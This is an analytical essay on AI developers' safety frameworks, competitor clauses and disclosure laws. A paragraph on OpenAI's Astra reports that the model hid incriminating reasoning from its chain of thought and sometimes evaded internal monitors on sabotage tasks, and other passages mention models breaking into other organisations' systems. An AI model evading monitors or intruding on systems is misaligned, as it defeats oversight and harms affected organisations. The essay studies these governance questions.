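Developers sometimes describe their procedures in looser terms without editing the policy. The 2025 framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for assessing the safeguards for each covered deployment. In a later post about how it manages risk from training to deployment, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. A reader cannot tell whether this is casual wording in a post that also covers routine research decisions or whether it reflects a reduced role for the group.

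### Deciding that a model is below the threshold

Many safeguards in a framework become mandatory only when a model reaches a capability threshold, so a developer can avoid them by concluding that the model falls just short. This conclusion is often a matter of judgment. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve developers below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate, because the developers' thresholds often rely on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

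Anthropic faced such a decision in February 2026 with its model Claude Opus 4.6. If the model had been able to fully automate entry-level AI research, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. The company decided that Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and involved assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had committed to do when it launched the previous model. The public therefore got much of the relevant analysis, which reduced the harm a mistaken judgment could do.

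After the Hugging Face break-in, several outside experts thought that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model can meet it in either of two ways:

- by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems, without human intervention;
- by devising and carrying out a novel attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

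Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Nolan that the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the criteria. Johnson agreed, but conceded that the flaws the models exploited might not have been serious enough to count as "all severity levels". That objection applies only to the first way of meeting the threshold. The second depends on whether the attack was novel and whether Hugging Face was well protected, and reasonable people could disagree about both.

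OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models had reached the threshold. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that OpenAI had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. OpenAI later called Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, the first model it had designated as Critical. So OpenAI never applied the Critical rules to the models that attacked Hugging Face, although it paused some training and tightened its controls afterwards.

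### The promise to halt development

OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The framework then required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The following table shows what OpenAI did, according to its own posts. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model improves by receiving rewards.

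| Date (2026) | OpenAI's assessment of Astra | Work on hold | Work that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Critical capability cannot be ruled out | Internal activities that did not meet stricter security controls | Activities that met them |
| 18 August | May be Critical | The largest planned reinforcement learning run and many other workloads | Some Astra training and evaluation, and smaller-scale training |
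| 28 August | No formal designation yet | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run, which OpenAI restarted |
| 1 September | Critical | Some smaller experimental runs | Preparation for release |
| 3 September | Critical | None announced for the release | Release of GPT-6 Astra |

Before the 18 August post, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, including some of Astra's training. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI said the delays were very costly, but it never announced that it had stopped all development of Astra.

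OpenAI could argue that the duty to halt began only when it formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, by which time stronger controls were in place. This fits poorly with its other framework, in which OpenAI says it treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, "out of an abundance of caution". However, OpenAI presents this as an example of its practice, not as a binding rule.

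A better defence is that OpenAI promised to halt only until it had "specified" adequate safeguards, which might take much less time than building and testing them. OpenAI reached its preliminary conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August and announced stricter controls the next day, so on a literal reading the halt could have ended within hours.

Without the expected update to the framework, outsiders had no published Critical standard to compare those controls with. It is therefore hard to prove that OpenAI broke its promise, but also hard to accept that most readers would have understood "halt further development" to mean a partial pause.

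OpenAI justified the release under the ordinary test in section 4.2, saying that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. It did not appeal to the competitor clause. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass the model's cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI also planned to limit the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers.

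Some of the published evidence was less favorable. OpenAI monitors Astra partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there, and that it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when instructed to carry out certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI noted that these results came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall to violate safety restrictions. Another developer could decide from the same results that the safeguards were not yet sufficient.

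In these posts, OpenAI told the public far more about Astra than an acknowledgment under section 4.3 would have required. It did not explain what weight, if any, it gave to the risk from other companies' models.

### Lowering safeguards silently

A developer could also weaken its safeguards without telling anyone. If OpenAI did this under section 4.3 because of a rival, it would break its promise to acknowledge the adjustment.

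Many ways of lowering safeguards would be hard to see from outside the company. A developer could make a misuse filter less sensitive, monitor a smaller share of conversations or assign fewer people to review alerts without releasing a new model or editing its policy. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not clearly promise to update its published disclosures if it weakens the protections on a model already in use. A significant change in how it deploys a model can require a new internal assessment, but OpenAI would not necessarily publish that assessment.

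The main obstacle to lowering safeguards without acknowledging it is probably the company's own staff, since several people would normally have to know about any sizeable change. OpenAI's employees can request a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation on a model's capability level, and they can report suspected violations. Anthropic expanded its reporting channels in February 2026 and gave employees a way to ask informally about potential violations. These arrangements make a change harder to hide, but employees still have to notice it, recognise it as a violation and be willing to report it.

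There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a frontier developer silently lowering its safeguards because of a competitor. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a successful case would leave no public record. OpenAI's monitoring had a gap before its models broke into Hugging Face. As far as outsiders know, the gap was not a lowering of safeguards, since OpenAI had not claimed to monitor every run. But OpenAI described the extent of the gap only in August, after the break-in.

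### The record of invocations

No developer appears to have formally invoked a competitor clause. OpenAI did not cite section 4.3 in its August and September posts about Astra, and Anthropic's public log to May 2026 records no use of its footnote. Anthropic came closest in February 2026, when it replaced its policy instead of using the exception and justified the change partly by the limits of acting alone.

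OpenAI must publicly acknowledge any adjustment it makes under the clause, so the lack of any known announcement suggests that it has not used the clause in the way it promised. Competitors could still have affected its safeguards by influencing an ordinary decision that its safeguards were sufficient or a rewrite of its policy.

The absence of an acknowledgment under OpenAI's clause also does not show that the requirement deters opportunistic use. OpenAI may have had few occasions to use the clause. When it adopted the clause in April 2025, the company believed that its models could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards, so it had few burdensome protections to relax. It did not treat a model as High in cybersecurity until ten months later. Perhaps no rival has met the clause's conditions since then, or OpenAI could not confirm that one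 had. A developer might also have preferred a way to lower safeguards that required less proof and no announcement.

All of these explanations, including deterrence, predict no invocations so far, so the record gives little reason to favour one over another. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know when a rival's conduct gave a developer grounds to use its clause, and whether the developer's safeguards changed at about that time. Developers do not systematically publish this information.

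## What the law requires developers to disclose

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large AI developers to publish a safety framework and explain significant changes to it. The European Union has a code of practice with similar rules. None of the three state laws specifically addresses safeguards lowered because of a competitor, but a developer that lowers them may still owe the public or a regulator an explanation, regardless of its voluntary commitments.

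### California

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) places most of its duties on "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. This threshold is much lower than the one in OpenAI's own definition of severe harm.

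Under SB 53, a developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The justification can be short, since it does not have to name a rival or estimate the remaining risk. However, the developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. A company that weakened a safeguard to keep up with a rival but published a purely technical reason could therefore break the law.

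Other required disclosures might also reveal weaker safeguards. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and of the steps it took to follow its framework. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, by default every three months. These internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so officials could learn about weaker protections on an unreleased model without the public finding out.

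A developer could still make a misuse filter less sensitive on a model it has already released. The filter is usually separate from the model, so the developer could argue that it has not released a "substantially modified version" of the model. SB 53 leaves each developer to describe in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk lets a developer disregard the risk from information its model provides if the public can already get similar information "from a source other than a foundation model", such as a textbook. Similar information from a rival's chatbot would not be enough. The developer could still argue that its model does not "materially contribute" to harm that a rival's model would have enabled anyway.

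Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which apply to missing documents, false statements and a developer's failure to comply with its own framework. Penalties are limited to $1 million per violation. Amendments reduced that maximum from $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act repeats California's 30-day rule almost word for word (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster concludes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. One small difference is that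 a developer in New York must describe its approach "in detail".

New York's law also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. The law allows the office to consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. Under such a rule, a regulator could receive notices that developers would otherwise only post on their websites. In May 2026 the law's sponsor introduced another bill, also titled *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which would set minimum standards for the frameworks.

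Illinois's SB 315, enacted as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework from January 2028, with the same 30-day rule. They must also hire an independent auditor every year. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the audit requirement the most significant difference among the three state laws (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

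The auditor can see unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, and must report any material deviation from the law's framework rules, with an explanation and rationale. Those rules require the developer to follow its framework, so the report should include any unannounced departure from it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If the developer used a valid exception, it would have complied with its framework, so the audit might add little.

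### The European Union

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is one way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs the code must explain "how and why" it has changed its framework after any update, even a minor one. It must also give an unredacted copy of the updated framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of confirming the update.

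The public may get less detail than the AI Office. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as a "publicly available summary" of the framework it keeps for the EU, and the AI Office must respect legal protections for confidential information.

The code also covers changes in practice. A signatory must reassess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that it is not following the framework or that the framework is no longer adequate. The European Commission gives the example of safeguards that have become materially less effective. The assessment must list any failures to follow the framework and the reasons for them. Weakening a filter on an existing model could therefore trigger a reassessment in Europe even if it required no announcement in California.

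Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For models already on the market when the rules began in August 2025, enforcement starts in 2027, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The AI Act limits fines on providers of general-purpose models to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines are for breaking the Act, which a developer does not necessarily do by departing from the code.

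| Law | Who learns of a change to the framework | When | What the developer must say | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The public | Within 30 days, if the change is material | A justification | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The public | Within 30 days, if the change is material | A justification | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
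| Illinois, SB 315 (framework rules from January 2028) | The public, and an auditor each year | Within 30 days, if the change is material | A justification. The auditor separately explains material deviations | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office | Within five business days of confirming any update | How and why the framework changed | Under the AI Act, 3% of turnover or €15 million |

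Suppose a developer weakens the biology section of its framework on 1 March 2028 and confirms the update that day. The AI Office should have the new text by 8 March, and the public should have the text and a justification by 31 March. An auditor in Illinois might not report on the change until 2029.

### Is using a competitor clause a "material modification"?

The example assumes that the developer edits its framework. If the framework already contains a competitor clause, the developer could claim that using the clause follows the framework and modifies nothing. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, notes that SB 53 does not define "material modification". New York and Illinois use the same phrase without defining it. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, but only those of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

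There is a good textual argument that a developer is complying with its framework when it uses the clause. Suppose a framework requires strong filters on a dangerous model unless a rival has released a comparable model without them. If a rival does so and the company relaxes its filters, the framework's wording stays the same. The law requires the company to publish "the modified frontier AI framework", but there would be no modified text to publish. Frameworks contain many conditional rules, and few people would say that a developer modifies its framework when it adds safeguards because a model has crossed a threshold. The public could also have read the exception as soon as the company published it.

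Using a clause that reserves the right to change safeguards arguably modifies the framework. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for handling catastrophic risk, so a company that writes a new internal protocol with weaker filters has changed its documented protocols even if its website stays the same. California's legislators also directed that the law "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", and in their findings they called for "timely and accurate information" for the government and the public. If using such a clause never counted as a modification, a developer could reserve the right to change any safeguard and might never have to justify a change again.

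Whether lowering safeguards under a clause about competitors counts as a material modification probably depends on how much the clause settles in advance. A clause that specifies which weaker filters will apply is an ordinary conditional rule, so using it looks like compliance. OpenAI's clause doesn't specify the new level of safeguards, and whatever level is chosen would then apply to later models in the same area. Choosing that level is hard to distinguish from writing a new rule, so a court could reasonably call it a material modification. But the text is ambiguous enough that a developer's lawyers could disagree in good faith.

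A developer can rely on the compliance argument only if it met the clause's conditions. If its legal framework allowed weaker safeguards only after a public acknowledgment, lowering them without one would violate the framework, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. SB 53's good-faith exception covers only false statements, not failures to follow a framework. A developer could therefore make its acknowledgment requirement legally enforceable by including the clause in its legal framework.

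OpenAI names the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53, but its clause on adjusting safeguards in response to competitors is in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework. Adjusting safeguards under that clause would not change the text of the Frontier Governance Framework, and failing to acknowledge the adjustment would not by itself violate that framework. A regulator could argue that the two documents form a single legal framework, because OpenAI writes that they "together describe OpenAI's practices" and the Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who makes deployment decisions. OpenAI could reply that it uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

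If a regulator accepted that reply, the question would be whether OpenAI had changed anything described in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework commits the company to "appropriate safety mitigations" and lists few specific protections against misuse. If OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable, it could weaken its filters considerably and the framework's description would still be accurate.

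OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, three months after the dispute over whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed extra safeguards against misalignment. If the Preparedness Framework was then serving as the framework that California law required, the disagreement over the phrase "in conjunction with" was also about whether OpenAI had broken that law.

The question matters less in Europe. The European Commission's code requires developers to describe in their frameworks, at a high level, the safeguards needed at each level of risk, and to keep that description up to date. If using a competitor clause changed those safeguards, the developer would have to update the framework, explain why and notify the AI Office. A small change might not affect a high-level description, but the code requires signatories to interpret their commitments in light of the goal of assessing and reducing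 risk, which makes it harder to argue that such a change requires no update.

### Protection for employees who report a change

Employees may be the only people who know that a company has quietly lowered its safeguards. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue and recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

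A broken acknowledgment promise fits these conditions poorly. Suppose a safety researcher at OpenAI discovers that the company has used its competitor clause without saying so. Breaking a promise in the Preparedness Framework may not violate SB 53, for the reasons above. The researcher would have to point to something else, such as a misleading public statement, or reasonably believe that the change was dangerous. The company could then answer that the rival had already created the danger. The researcher does not have to prove the danger, but would be taking a considerable risk on an unsettled legal question.

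SB 53's new whistleblower protections do not cover disclosures to journalists. They might also exclude an engineer who adjusts a filter but has no responsibility for safety incidents. The law leaves California's general whistleblower protections in place for employees the new ones don't cover. The California Legislature removed contractors from the new protections before passing the bill. Even a successful report may stay out of public view, because reports from covered employees are exempt from the public records law. The attorney general will publish only anonymised totals and summaries, starting in 2027.

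California's SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the reporting employee monthly updates, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents these requirements as an advance that Illinois made over California. Illinois also lets employees report to the state's emergency management agency. Unlike SB 53, its Act does not let them sue over retaliation, so they would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York's Act has no whistleblower section.

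### What a listed company would owe investors

A developer with publicly traded shares also has duties to its investors. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta are already publicly traded, and both have published frameworks with standards that depend on what competitors do. In the United States, listed companies must describe the material risks to their business in prospectuses and annual reports. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

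This test concerns investments, so its result can differ from that of a public safety test. Weakening a biology filter might greatly increase the danger to the public but have little expected effect on profits. A smaller change might matter to investors if it exposed the company to lawsuits or drove away a major customer. American companies also have no general duty to announce all material information immediately. They must report certain events within days, but changes to AI safeguards are not among them.

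Securities law is stricter about misleading statements than about silence. The US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence alone does not violate the main rule against securities fraud, but a half-truth can. A company that advertised strong safeguards to investors after quietly relaxing them could be liable if the difference was material. Warnings about future risks can also mislead. In a 2021 case against Alphabet, a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue over filings that presented a risk as hypothetical when, they alleged, it had already materialised. A prospectus warning that a developer "may" lower its safeguards because of competitors could mislead investors in the same way if the developer had already lowered them.

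The fraud rule also applies when a private company sells shares. Investors can sue for their losses, whereas New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their AI laws. An investor must still show a financial loss and, in a fraud case, that the company intended to deceive or was reckless.

### Federal pre-emption

Federal law could displace the state rules. President Trump has issued an executive order directing federal agencies to contest state AI rules they consider too burdensome. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (April 2026) warned that the California and New York laws "could run afoul" of such efforts. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Congress would have to override the law, or a court would have to find that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. SB 53 expressly does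 not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

The states also allow federal rules to replace some of their own. California and New York let officials accept compliance with a comparable federal standard, but only for reporting safety incidents, so a developer would still have to publish and justify changes to its framework. Illinois allows a federal standard to replace its whole Act if the standard meets several conditions, including comparable incident reporting and independent audits. Those conditions do not specifically require a federal version of the 30-day rule, so Illinois law might no longer require a developer that followed the federal standard to justify changes to its framework.

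## Does having to announce a change deter opportunistic use?

No AI law clearly requires a developer to explain every use of a competitor clause, so an acknowledgment requirement has to deter mainly through reputation. The argument that it does so has three premises:

- Announcing weaker safeguards costs a developer something.
- It costs an opportunist more than it costs a developer with a sound case.
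- Hiding the change costs an opportunist more still.

Political scientists have studied similar promises between governments, and two of their ideas apply here.

### Audience costs and escape clauses

James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) explains why public threats can be believable. A leader who publicly threatens another country and then backs down loses support at home, which Fearon called an audience cost. In his model, this cost grows as the confrontation continues, and the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down.

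A developer that publishes a safety framework makes a promise in front of an audience that includes its staff, customers, investors and regulators, some of whom may trust it less if it later weakens the framework. But outsiders often can't see whether a company has made a misuse filter less sensitive, whereas everyone can see whether a government has backed down from a public commitment. By including a competitor clause, the company also warns its audience in advance that it may lower its safeguards. The clause requires the developer to announce the change, but it probably also makes the announcement less embarrassing, because the developer can claim to have kept its word.

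Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner studied a closer parallel in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). Many trade agreements contain escape clauses, which let a government temporarily raise barriers when it comes under unexpected political pressure at home. Rosendorff and Milner argue that these clauses make agreements more durable, provided that governments have to give something up to use them. If they have to give up too little, they use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little, but if they have to give up too much, they break the agreement instead. In this model, the trade institution has to verify that the government made the required sacrifice, but it doesn't have to punish anyone.

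No institution sets the penalty for using a competitor clause in AI, so the penalty depends on how the public reacts. A government that accepts a penalty to use a trade escape clause shows that it is under unusual pressure, which is the situation the clause exists for. But a developer that accepts serious damage to its reputation shows that it has a lot to gain from weaker safeguards. That might be because a rival's dangerous model has made the safeguards pointless, or because the developer is losing customers. Outsiders can't tell which reason applies just from the developer's willingness to accept the damage.

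### When silence is the better bet

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer would gain G = 100 by lowering its safeguards without a good reason. If it announces the change, it loses A = 150 in trust and business. If it says nothing, outsiders find out with probability q, and the developer then loses D = 400, because people punish the deception as well as the weaker safeguards.

| What the opportunist does | Expected cost | Gain minus cost |
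|---|---|---|
| Keeps its safeguards | 0 | 0 |
| Lowers them and announces it | 150 | −50 |
| Lowers them silently, with a 20% chance of detection | 80 | 20 |
| Lowers them silently, with a 50% chance of detection | 200 | −100 |

With a 20% chance of detection, silence pays. With a 50% chance, the opportunist does best by keeping its safeguards. An opportunist will choose the cheaper of the two ways to lower them, so:

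deterrence = the smaller of A and qD

The requirement works only if this figure is larger than G.

Exposure can therefore do more damage than an announcement and still fail to deter the developer. In the example it does almost three times as much damage, but the developer takes the risk because the chance of exposure is only 20%. Harsher criticism of companies that announce changes would not help either. If A rose from 150 to 1,000, this developer would still lower its safeguards silently and come out 20 ahead. Better detection would help, because once q passes 25%, the developer can expect a net loss from lowering its safeguards silently. Above 37.5%, announcing the change does less expected damage than silence, and further improvements in detection add no deterrence.

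The loss from announcing a change can also be too small to deter opportunistic use. If A were only 60, the opportunist would announce the change and keep a profit of 40. The public would still learn about the weaker safeguards.

The real value of q probably varies a lot with the type of change. Anyone can compare two versions of a published policy, though few people do. In 2025 Anthropic's version history page did not highlight a change to an early promise about ASL-4, the company's next tier of safeguards. A marked-up PDF linked from the page did discuss the change, and a journalist wrote about it. Unannounced changes to what a company does, such as monitoring fewer conversations, are much harder to spot.

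A developer can also weaken its protections without announcing anything or breaking a rule, for example by deciding that a model falls just short of a capability threshold. If the developer lost 30 in credibility by doing this, the loss would be smaller than under either option in the table, and total deterrence would fall to 30. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of Anthropic's current policy, described similar pressure under the old one. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not think the company had actually made unreasonable decisions. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, likewise report that the burdens attached to a threshold gave Anthropic an incentive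 not to declare that it had reached it.

### When outsiders can't tell a good reason from a bad one

Suppose the example also includes a developer with a sound case for lowering its safeguards. Like the opportunist, it would gain 100, and the chance of detection is 50%, so neither company wants to act silently. If the public could tell the two apart, the developer with the sound case might lose 40 by announcing, while the opportunist might lose 150. Only the developer with the sound case would then go ahead, which is what the requirement's supporters want.

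If the public can't tell which announcement is opportunistic, it has to treat both the same way. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that any such announcement is opportunistic, and so impose the average of the two penalties, which is 95. Both developers then lower their safeguards. If people put the chance slightly higher, at 60%, the penalty rises to 106 and both developers keep their safeguards in place.

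The result can be worse if the two companies have different amounts to gain. At a cost of 106, a sound developer that would gain 80 keeps safeguards that no longer achieve much, while an opportunist that would gain 120 drops safeguards that still matter. Poor detection would also give even the developer with a good case a reason to hide what it was doing. If q fell to 20%, silence would cost 80, less than either 95 or 106.

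Outsiders could tell a justified change from an opportunistic one only with evidence about the rival's model, its protections and the remaining risk. OpenAI's clause requires a one-line acknowledgment that provides none of this, so people would have to judge the decision by how much they already trusted the company.

Karnofsky wanted the public to judge a change on its merits. He thought it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but that a company shouldn't be faulted merely for loosening a commitment. The second premise of the deterrence argument holds only if the audience judges changes this way, and the response to his own rewrite suggests that such audiences are rare.

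### What Anthropic gave up, and why

No developer has formally invoked a competitor clause, so the closest test of whether announcing a change hurts the developer is Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. The company openly cited competition as a reason for promising less.

Anthropic's most important concession was to drop its statement that it would not train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund read the old wording as implying a promise to pause. Anthropic also moved a demanding security standard, designed to stop governments from stealing model weights, from its own commitments to its industry-wide recommendations. It no longer promised that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, it would make an "affirmative case" that it had controlled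 the risks.

The rewrite is an imperfect test because Anthropic did not lower any protection that was already in place. Announcing an actual cut might provoke a stronger reaction. But a cut in one area might attract much less attention than the end of a well-known promise.

Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In its policy, Anthropic concedes that this "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore acted on a forecast about its competitors, which OpenAI's clause would not have allowed.

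Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. Its tests could no longer show that the biological risk from its models was low, but they couldn't show that it was high either, which made it difficult to persuade anyone else to act. The federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards that the old policy implied.

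Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year, and he described it mainly as correcting design flaws. He believed Anthropic could not protect its models against state-backed attackers in time unless it paused development, possibly for years. He expected a pause by Anthropic alone to make the company look alarmist and energise its competitors, who might find it easier to raise money and recruit.

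He also considered whether Anthropic should have kept the old policy and used its escape clause. He thought this would not have been obviously wrong, but he leaned against it. In the political climate of early 2026, he expected that invoking the clause would not worry anyone or lead them to act, and that other developers would learn they could scrap a commitment once it became inconvenient. This prediction damages the deterrence argument because he knew the company well. However, he had a policy to defend, and Anthropic never tried the alternative.

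### How people reacted

Many people who follow AI safety closely were angry about the rewrite. The blogger thezvi collected their responses in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and argued that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on. Most mainstream coverage also described the rewrite as a retreat from the company's core safety promises. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, mocked the company for abandoning what it had asked people to trust. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports a milder response from Chris Painter of METR, who liked the emphasis on transparent reporting but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises without any single moment that sets off an alarm.

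Much of the anger was about how firm the old promise had seemed. Karnofsky conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have gotten the impression that the policy bound Anthropic to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company to pause. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wanted people to hold the company accountable for breaking its word.

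Williams and Freund largely agreed with Anthropic's justification, and their view of the rewrite improved as they studied it. Others saw a familiar pattern of a company giving in to competitive pressure. People who had read the same documents disagreed about whether the reason was sound, and some who accepted it still thought Anthropic should face consequences. This is close to the case in which a company faces the same consequences for good and bad reasons.

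The responses are some evidence that people would punish a secret change more than an announced one. thezvi wrote that breaking the commitments officially showed more integrity than breaking them silently later, and thanked Anthropic for saying so in advance. Williams and Freund also preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that the company would not keep. These statements are about a hypothetical deception, but they suggest that D is larger than A, at least for this audience.

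### What the rewrite cost Anthropic

Anthropic lost trust, and some people said so themselves. One reader told the blogger thezvi that they would no longer take any of Anthropic's corporate statements at face value. Thezvi concluded that people should now treat the company's commitments as statements of intent.

Trust had been valuable to Anthropic. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued that the company and its staff had used the old commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict ones. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, disputed parts of this but accepted that the policy had played some role in recruitment. If future recruits discount Anthropic's promises, the company will have lost some of that value, even if nobody can measure the loss.

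No resignation or lost contract appears to have been publicly linked to the rewrite. This is only weak evidence that the rewrite did the developer little harm, because employees and customers often leave without giving reasons, and people who decided not to apply because of it would be almost impossible to count.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes the effect even harder to isolate. CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was threatening to label Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not comply with the Pentagon's demands, and that AI researchers were applauding its stance. The Pentagon applied the label on 5 March, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*. So within two weeks of the rewrite, Anthropic was gaining admirers and putting an important customer at risk for reasons unrelated to it.

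Anthropic's later commercial success doesn't settle the question either. The company has since raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, but investors may have cared more about its products, and nobody knows what they would have paid if it had kept its old policy. Product quality can outweigh a customer's objections. Engadget reported that, during the Pentagon dispute, a defence official told Axios the government was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now".

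Nine months later, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described mounting criticism of the company from the AI safety community, which Anthropic had once counted as its closest ally. This suggests that Anthropic's standing in that community had not recovered, but a lot had happened in the meantime, including tests in which its models broke into other organisations' systems.

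The first premise therefore seems true, but the harm to the developer may be too small to deter opportunistic use. Announcing a weaker policy reduced trust in Anthropic among people who already cared a great deal about AI safety. There is no good evidence that it hurt the company much with customers or investors, whose reactions would matter more to a developer acting for commercial advantage.

### Companies with less trust to lose

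How much a developer loses by announcing a change depends on how much its audience trusted the policy beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI developers, said he would probably have felt betrayed if he had ever put any faith in Anthropic's policy. He hadn't, so the company could not lose his trust by rewriting it.

OpenAI may already have lost some of this trust. When it adopted its competitor clause in April 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus told Goldman and Kahn that the company was signalling that nothing it said about AI safety was "carved in stone". Tegmark said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". OpenAI drew this criticism for reserving the right to lower its safeguards, before it had lowered any under the clause. People who reacted this way would have less confidence left to withdraw if OpenAI later used the clause, so A might be lower for OpenAI than for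 a company whose promises people still believed.

The reader who stopped taking Anthropic's statements at face value complained in the same comment on thezvi's post that safety advocates were punishing Anthropic more for breaking its promises than they punished OpenAI for taking safety less seriously. If that is true, companies could conclude that a vague policy is safest for their reputation, because a developer that promises little has little to acknowledge.

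### How the duty to explain works inside a company

The best evidence that having to explain a change can deter it comes from Anthropic's staff. In May 2025 the company published a report on the safeguards, including filters, that it had introduced against biological and chemical misuse. Karnofsky recalled that when colleagues later discussed exempting customers from the filters or changing how the filters worked, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He thought this discouraged, but did not forbid, changes that would increase risk.

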